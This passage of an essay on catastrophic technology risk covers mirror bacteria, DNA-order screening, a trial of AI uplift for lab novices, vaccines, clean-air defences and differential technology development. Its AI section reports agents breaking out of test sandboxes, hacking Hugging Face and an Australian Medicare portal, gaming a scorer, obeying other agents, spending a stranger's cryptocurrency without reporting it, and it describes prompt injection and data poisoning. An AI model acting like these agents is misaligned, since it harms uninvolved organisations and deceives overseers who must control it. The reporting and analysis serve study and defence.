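The warning is theoretical, since no such organism exists. A mirror bacterium might not find enough to eat, because most food has the wrong form. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports the counterargument that it could spread even where usable nutrients were scarce, because it might lack natural predators. Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that creating a mirror bacterium isn't feasible now and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away.

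The case for stopping work toward mirror bacteria is strong even if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, because the world would lose little. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules for medicines without making a mirror bacterium. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had once hoped to create mirror life, and the signatories believe that nobody is trying to now.

Mirror life is so far a counterexample to Rees's forecast that someone will do whatever can be done, but restraint has been easy because the work is hard, expensive and not very useful. Restraint will be harder if the work becomes cheap. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that the United States must involve China and not only U.S. allies, because a mirror bacterium that escaped in any country could threaten all of them. It also advises against secrecy, which could start the competition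 everyone wants to avoid.

### Checking orders for DNA

Most laboratories that need a particular stretch of DNA buy it from a company. Many of these companies compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a plausible reason for ordering it. A person who lacks the skill to make DNA therefore has to buy it from a seller who can refuse. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), a review of the practice, finds that these checks have made it harder to buy known dangerous sequences unnoticed from the companies that carry them out.

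The checks look for resemblance to known threats, so they could miss a protein that AI has redesigned to do the same job without looking much like the original. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening programs could not reliably detect proteins of concern that had been redesigned with freely available AI software. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team then spent ten months confidentially developing a patch and distributed it to DNA companies around the world before publishing.

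Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes* reports that the repaired screening detects about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. An undetected design may still do nothing, so the remaining 3 per cent is not the chance that an attack would succeed. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current AI tools cannot easily produce designs that both work and escape the updated checks.

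In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the repaired programs against customers who try harder to disguise an order. They concluded that the best current versions hold up well against widely used design tools, but they expect this kind of screening to fail if future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screeners would then need a program that predicts what a sequence does, and none is ready for use. Many of the 13 people who wrote the study work for companies or organisations that sell or promote screening, though they published screening's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

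The episode went better than most of the software repairs in Project Glasswing. There are few DNA companies, they knew one another, and the researchers kept quiet until the patch was ready. But the patch does nothing about companies that don't screen their orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members all agree to screen, has said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. A buyer they refuse may look for a company in the other 20 per cent.

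Price is no longer a good reason not to screen DNA orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated service that keeps customers' orders confidential and can also run on DNA-making machines in the buyer's own laboratory. It argues that governments have held back from regulating partly to avoid putting their own companies at a disadvantage. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, the United Kingdom, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening, but guidance alone will not make a company screen if it profits from not doing so.

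Some RAND researchers want to control access to data too. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), one of them, Guerra, proposes that only legitimate scientists should have access to the biological datasets most useful for causing harm. Axios points out that such limits could slow research. They would probably be hardest on scientists at small or unfamiliar institutions, who would have the most trouble proving they are legitimate. The software that designs disguised toxins also has protective uses. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) notes that researchers have used such tools to design proteins that attach to influenza and COVID-19 viruses, which could lead to new tests and treatments.

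### Can AI turn a novice into a virologist?

Rees's fear of the lone attacker depends on whether untrained people can acquire laboratory skills. Uplift is how much more an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task than other available means do. The best test of uplift so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

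The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

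Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. This difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

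This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or it could have more than doubled it. A large increase, such as fivefold, looks unlikely for those models and users.

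Tests on computers gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on written and coding problems in biology from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. A novice can copy a correct answer from a screen, but AI can't hold the pipette or notice that the cells look unhealthy. Knowing what to do was therefore a smaller part of the difficulty than many people had assumed.

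The laboratory trial may understate the danger in some respects. Its models date from mid-2025, and since then developers have released much more capable ones and people have become better at using them. A better-trained person might also gain more from AI than a beginner, because he could tell when its advice was wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial was also easier for the novices than a real attempt would be. They did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or keep their work secret, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish.

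### What vaccines achieved against COVID-19

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and the vaccine company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Almost all the remaining time went on testing and manufacture. Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine on 2 December, nearly 11 months after the sequence was published. No earlier vaccine against a new disease had been developed nearly as quickly. But the WHO estimates that at least three million people died because of the pandemic in 2020, when very few people had received a dose.

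Researchers disagree about how many lives the vaccines saved. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year. In a 2025 study, John Ioannidis and colleagues put the figure at about 2.5 million up to October 2024. Watson's team assumed that without vaccines, governments would not have tightened their restrictions to compensate, which probably makes their estimate too high. Ioannidis's team assumed a lower death rate among infected people. Even by their estimate, the vaccines saved more than 600,000 lives a year.

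That lower figure allows a rough comparison with the danger. If an engineered pandemic would kill 100 million people, its yearly chance would have to exceed about 0.6 per cent for the expected deaths to outnumber the lives that this one group of vaccines saved each year. Counting biotechnology's other medical benefits would raise the threshold. The absence of a known engineered pandemic since 2000 is compatible with a yearly chance well above or well below that threshold. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the comparison changes greatly, because the WHO attributes about 15 million deaths to the pandemic by the end of 2021 alone.

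The speed of vaccine development in 2020 may also be hard to repeat, because scientists had already studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which part of the virus to target. There is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of work, and an attacker could choose a pathogen that is hard to vaccinate against. Rich countries also vaccinated much of their populations before many poor countries had received a significant number of doses.

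In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. In War on the Rocks (2026), an RNA scientist calls on Congress to restore the funding and on the Pentagon to pay for manufacturing capacity. He argues that adversaries can now design and deploy an engineered pathogen in weeks, while countermeasures can take years. His laboratory contributed to Moderna's mRNA vaccine, so he has an interest in the question. His claim about attackers is also hard to reconcile with the trial in which most novices could not complete the basic tasks in eight weeks, though a government's weapons programme would employ experts. The case for the vaccines does not depend on that claim, since people would need them just as much in a natural pandemic.

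### Defences that work against any pathogen

Vaccines take time because much of the work can't start until scientists know which pathogen they are facing. Some other defences can be in place before then. For example, a filter that removes tiny particles from the air will remove the viruses that cause influenza and COVID-19, as well as a virus that nobody has seen before.

Small effects add up in this kind of defence. Suppose that, for the disease that doubles every four days, cleaner indoor air prevents a quarter of infections and masks prevent a quarter of the rest. Together they prevent 44 per cent, and cases then double about every 24 days. After 100 days there would be about 18,000 cases instead of enough to infect everyone in the world. These effects are invented, and the true ones depend on how the disease spreads and how many people cooperate.

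Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can all make the air in buildings cleaner. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* says that far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, can inactivate at least 95 per cent of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people. How many infections it would prevent in an ordinary school is less certain, because children also meet on the bus and at home, and far-UVC lamps are still rare. A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred pounds. In 2023, engineers in the United States published a standard for the airflow that a building needs during an outbreak, but few governments require buildings to meet any such standard.

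Respirators, the tight-fitting masks that hospital staff use, are cheaper to provide and easier to store. When COVID-19 arrived, the American government's stockpile held about 12 million usable ones, and officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. Britain's health department bought £12.1 billion of protective equipment in 2020–21, much of it at inflated prices, then wrote off £8.7 billion of that because the goods were unusable, unneeded or worth less than it had paid. If a country instead bought ten million essential workers a reusable respirator with spare filters, at £40 each, it would spend £400 million on equipment that would last for years.

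Early warning makes all of this more effective. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American research project, reads the genetic material in sewage and other samples and looks for any sequence that is spreading, whether or not it comes from a known pathogen. The fall in sequencing prices that Tabarrok cited made this affordable. The American public health agency's sewage monitoring covers well over a hundred million people, but it mostly tests for a set list of diseases, so it could miss a new one.

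The time gained by detecting an outbreak early depends on how fast the disease spreads. Detecting it at 1,000 cases rather than 32,000 gains five doublings, or 20 days if cases double every four days and 100 days if they double every 20. This kind of surveillance is most valuable against infections that spread for a long time before making people ill, such as HIV, which circulated for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. But early detection helps only if governments act on it, and in early 2020 several had weeks of notice about COVID-19 and did little.

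In a severe pandemic the greatest danger may come from people staying at home, for good reason, when they are needed to run the water supply or drive food to the shops. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (RAND, 2025) therefore argues that the United States needs practical ways to keep such services going however bad the outbreak is. Such measures would address Rees's worry about hospitals and supermarkets more directly than a faster vaccine would. Public money mostly goes elsewhere. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* criticises the requirement that some funds in the American programme for buying protection against biological threats go mainly to drugs and vaccines, even where masks or clean air might do more good.

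## Does AI add dangers of its own?

AI speeds up the search for software flaws and might eventually give novices more help in biology, but in both cases people decide whether to attack or defend. AI systems also create new vulnerabilities. An outsider can misdirect a system by controlling what it reads, one fault in a popular model can disrupt thousands of institutions at once, and a system that works alone for hours may do things nobody authorised. During tests in 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of uninvolved organisations, although the harm confirmed so far is small.

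### Misdirecting an AI system

Conventional programs can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in an email as if its user had written it. This is called prompt injection. In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal information from its user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected.

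Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned later that year that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. An organisation can still limit the damage by restricting what a system can do. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but can't send anything has few ways to leak a secret. But it is much less useful, and businesses mostly buy these assistants to get work done without supervising every step.

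An attacker can also plant documents in the text that a model will be trained on. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The number needed was about the same for the smallest and largest models they tested, although the largest had learnt from more than 20 times as much text. A bigger training set may therefore protect a model less than one would expect. But gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiment did not show that so few documents could produce subtler and more dangerous behaviour. Nor did it show that the result holds for the much larger models now in use.

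### Depending on a few models

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system to decide which patients to see first, and each system has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day has trouble, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 failures come on the same day, about once every three years. On that day, each hospital's neighbours are in trouble too.

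Conventional software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. When ChatGPT failed for more than ten hours in June 2025, it mostly caused inconvenience, because people could still do the work themselves. That will be less true if employers stop keeping staff who know how to do it.

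Buying AI models from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Developers also share contractors. Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and a model under test got into a real website. OpenAI says Irregular has reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

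Relying on a few suppliers also has an advantage, as it does with rented software, because a developer can fix its model for every customer at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as running programs and visiting websites, without a person approving each one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it gives its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to.

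Two researchers from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an improvised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack.

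In the reasoning that the models write out as they work, the most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents found a way to get the answers by cheating, but a published description of the test suggested that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

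The agents obtained passwords and some private data from Hugging Face, and copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The agents also took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, but did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

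OpenAI's controls did little to limit the harm. The agents were looking for test answers, so most of Hugging Face's data was irrelevant to them, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Some agents declined to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Others were easily influenced. One agent had noted that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. This resembles prompt injection, but no human attacker wrote the message.

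OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not understand how serious this was. The outside investigators could not judge how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because their agreement with the company left that out. Outside researchers made public an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents had posted messages to one another on a German wiki (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

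### Other breaches

Anthropic had a similar problem. It disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during tests, according to a headline in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests had been set up wrongly and that one model had published a harmful program that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

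In the Australian case, the task was much more ordinary. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending could not get some of the figures it was looking for, and it broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the agency responsible until 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

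The agent had read statistics, file names and parts of the portal's program files, and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. Smalley and Greig (2026) say in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the portal held private information, but the government called it non-sensitive. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" and the agent's contact with three other Australian sites as normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Days later, OpenAI listed those three among the sites its models had accessed in unauthorised ways.

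The harm was small mainly because the portal held little sensitive information. Officials decided to move its data to a better-protected site. They also had to explain why their own systems had missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine this, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government plans to introduce a law on AI safety in 2027.

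By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a notice does not mean an agent saw private information or compromised a system. Some of the agents had only posted unwanted messages on websites. On 1 October, CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported that the attack on Hugging Face was still the most serious case OpenAI had found.

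### What the developers changed

OpenAI said in August that it was isolating its tests more strictly and restricting internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

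These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

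In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 cases. The figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

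### What AI protects

AI also prevents harm, and some of its benefits are better measured than its dangers. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have done harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better sign of how many dangerous cases were missed. These were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

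Insilico Medicine used AI to design a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The highest-dose group had only 18 people, so this encouraging result needs a larger trial. Factories and railways use AI to spot failing parts from changes in vibration or temperature, but many of the published figures on savings come from companies that sell the systems.

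Forecasting has improved more clearly. In 2023, Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast beat the leading European forecasting system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Google researchers reported the next year that their AI could predict extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as an existing global system could identify them on the day, even on rivers without gauges, which are common in poor countries. However, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the conventional European model was still better than AI at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. AI models learn from past weather, so they may be least reliable in the rare events that matter most for tail risk.

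People also use AI to watch other AI systems. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour. It estimates that one person would need 66 million years to read them, so AI systems filter the results in three rounds before researchers look at them, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is a weak test because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight about that attack. A monitor can also miss actions that an agent leaves out of its report. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an agent that spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and did not report it. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, argues that testers must examine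 the whole sequence of an agent's actions, since no single output shows the danger.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions can adapt to AI much as they adapted to electricity. They say an invention affects society only after people build products from it and organisations change how they work, which usually takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. Organisations are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes could do serious harm, so they have time to discover failures while these are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI with familiar methods, such as monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs, without having to guarantee that a model's aims are good.

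People who disagree think AI moves too fast for this cycle of failure and repair. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in useless rules, and those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may not notice a dangerous ability before release. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning and might be the last. Narayanan and Kapoor both contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, so the two camps disagree less about the facts than about what will happen next.

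The attack on Hugging Face counts against one part of the normal-technology argument. Slow adoption protects a hospital from an unreliable product it has not bought, but it did not protect Hugging Face or the Medicare portal from break-ins by agents that neither had chosen to use. The failures happened while the developer was still testing. Other parts of the argument hold up well, because this looks like an ordinary failure to use known precautions. OpenAI had not applied its own monitors to the tests, and it later found that the instructions and controls in its public product could make such attacks more than 100 times less common.

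Several kinds of evidence could help to settle the dispute:

| Evidence | If AI is a normal technology | If it breaks the cycle of repair | The record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures after a repair | The same kind becomes rarer | It returns in new forms | Another OpenAI agent escaped within a month of the August report |
| Time to stop an agent | Falls well below the time it needs to do harm | Agents speed up as fast as people do | Weeks in the summer, about two hours in September, if California is right |
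| Severity | Stays low as agents become more capable | Rises with each generation | OpenAI had found nothing worse than the July attack by October |
| Power given to agents | Institutions wait for proof of reliability | Competition makes them hurry | Few public figures |

Two hours is much better than several weeks, but it may still be too long. In July, agents found a general way to cheat within four hours of the first message on their new board, and hundreds of them were using a route into Hugging Face within hours of its discovery.

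The number of incidents is a poor guide, because OpenAI will find more of them the longer it searches its records. A rate, such as serious breaches per million hours of agent work, would be more useful, but even that could support both sides. If agents do ten times as much work and cause twice as many breaches, the rate falls by 80 per cent, but the number of victims probably doubles.

METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training caused the agents' failures, whether the developer's fixes would reliably prevent them, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR and three other groups access to its internal systems, including unreleased models and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance,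 and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons, Inc. Russia reports.

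## Can the balance be moved towards defence?

Governments and developers can move the balance towards defence in some fields, mainly by paying for protection that nobody has much reason to sell. Restrictions on a dangerous technology usually delay its spread without preventing it, so they are most useful when defenders can use the delay to finish their work.

### Choosing the order of inventions

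In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence when it arrived. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. This strategy is now called differential technology development. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, protective equipment and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

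The order in which technologies are invented matters, even if someone will eventually invent anything feasible. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea of influencing that order, discusses the objection that this inevitability makes such efforts futile. For example, smallpox and other diseases killed a large part of the population of the Americas after European ships arrived. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that vaccines could have come before ocean voyages, which would have prevented huge epidemics.

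In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommend advancing three kinds of technology. Safety technologies, such as the coded locks the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, change the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, protect people without changing the dangerous technology. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal, provide the same benefit with less danger.

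Solar power is good evidence that people can change when a technology arrives. The price of a panel falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it by about 89 per cent. Governments subsidised the first buyers, which increased shipments and let solar power compete with coal sooner. The Manhattan Project also sped up a technology, but Sandberg thinks it is a poor model because few problems attract a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

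The strategy also requires foresight, and experts have often lacked it. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft.

Speeding up protection needs less agreement than holding back a danger, because one perceptive backer can be enough for a good project to succeed, while one mistaken person can make a ban fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 laboratories could each release a risky organism, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one releases it. If ten funders, also deciding independently, each have a 20 per cent chance of seeing the value of a new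 air filter, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one pays for it. Sandberg uses this reasoning to argue for putting more effort into protective technology.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related strategy in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought AI needed unusual care. He called his alternative "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic".

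Buterin wants tools that protect people without giving a government or company more power over them. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and that people end up ruled by whoever is strongest where attack is easy. He also distrusts central authorities because they can cause disasters themselves, and gives the example of government-funded gain-of-function research, which he thinks may have started the COVID-19 pandemic.

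Some AI safety researchers replied that if extremely powerful AI is only a few years away, there won't be time to build the defences. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling argument against his essay and added two restrictions he might support. His first choice was legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The chips in large AI data centres would stop unless three international bodies all signed a new approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own armed forces.

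Buterin calls both measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The chip scheme also conflicts with his dislike of central power. All three bodies have to sign, so a government that gained control of one could shut down most of the world's AI.

### An easy case and a hard one

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most of the encryption that protects bank transfers and medical records. Cryptographers have designed new methods to resist such attacks, and the American standards agency published the first three standards in 2024. Sandberg treats this work as a clear case of differential technology development. It also fits Buterin's version, because anyone can use the new methods and they give nobody control over anyone else.

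New encryption needs to be in place well before a quantum computer can break the old kind, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reasoned that if secrets must stay safe for *x* years and replacing the old encryption takes *y* years, they could be exposed when *x* + *y* is greater than the number of years until such a computer arrives. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs eight years to change its systems should therefore start 28 years before then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to finish the change by 2035.

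An AI model that searches for software flaws is much harder to classify, because defenders can repair the flaws it finds and attackers can exploit them. Applying Sandbrink and colleagues' approach would therefore mean concentrating on timing, by giving the model to software maintainers first and speeding up repairs.

Buterin's principles give less support to letting a few companies decide who counts as a defender. He favours tools that help builders more than attackers, such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof is almost useless to an attacker, but it covers only what is in the specification, and proofs have usually been too expensive for anything but small, critical programs.

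Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can reliably sort technologies into defensive and offensive. He has heard some well-informed people call devices that connect brains to computers "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting for safety, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now include superintelligence. He recommends that independent assessors from different backgrounds regularly re-examine any project described as protective.

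### Early access and limits on release

A developer can give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, and admit everyone else later. This protects only the organisations that finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model. In the following invented examples, the clock starts when defenders get access:

| Organisation | Days to write and install the repairs | Safe if attackers catch up in 90 days? | Safe if they take a year? |
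|---|---:|---|---|
| A firm whose software updates itself | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital that relies on a volunteer's program | 180 | No | Yes |
| A factory that can't update a machine until it replaces it | 3,000 | No | No |

Attackers may catch up by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best were about a year behind the best closed models, and in October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so they don't show how fast the gap is closing. Both may also understate the gap, because some developers tune their models to do well on tests. If the gap is nearer three months than a year, staged access gives the hospital little protection.

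Developers can limit what a model does while it runs on their own computers, but once they release it for download, users can train it to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that limits on model access and hardware exports may buy time but are "unlikely to be comprehensive or durable", and that long-term security will probably depend more on resilience.

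A restriction can be worth having even if it is temporary or some people get around it. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still useful. Some restrictions may last longer than the gap between models suggests. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to match them.

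Sandberg looked at past bans and found that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the rules. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and there has been little interest in them since. In the same decade the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and largely failed, because code crosses borders easily. By these criteria, governments have a much better chance of controlling the data centres that train the largest AI models than of controlling models people have already downloaded.

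### Deciding what to publish

In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. They argued that publication does less harm if attackers would have found the information anyway or couldn't use it, and more good if defenders can find a remedy and spread it easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since a supplier can send a patch to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same openness would suit their field, because no software update can stop people from believing convincing fakes.

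A simple remedy can still be too expensive for wide use. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze described how someone with an ordinary key to an office building could work out the master key. Locksmiths had long known the method, so secrecy mostly kept it from the buildings' owners. But an owner who learned of it might have to replace every lock to protect the building.

Secrecy has its own problems. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes the dilemma of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. He could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without explaining the danger, but explaining it spread the idea. American physicists eventually stopped publishing on the subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that their papers had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin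 about it.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks researchers should identify dangerous inventions before anyone makes them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes a map of possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that funders could avoid the dangerous branches. But a detailed public map would also show attackers where to look, so its makers would face Szilard's dilemma over the whole of technology.

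### Liability and security standards

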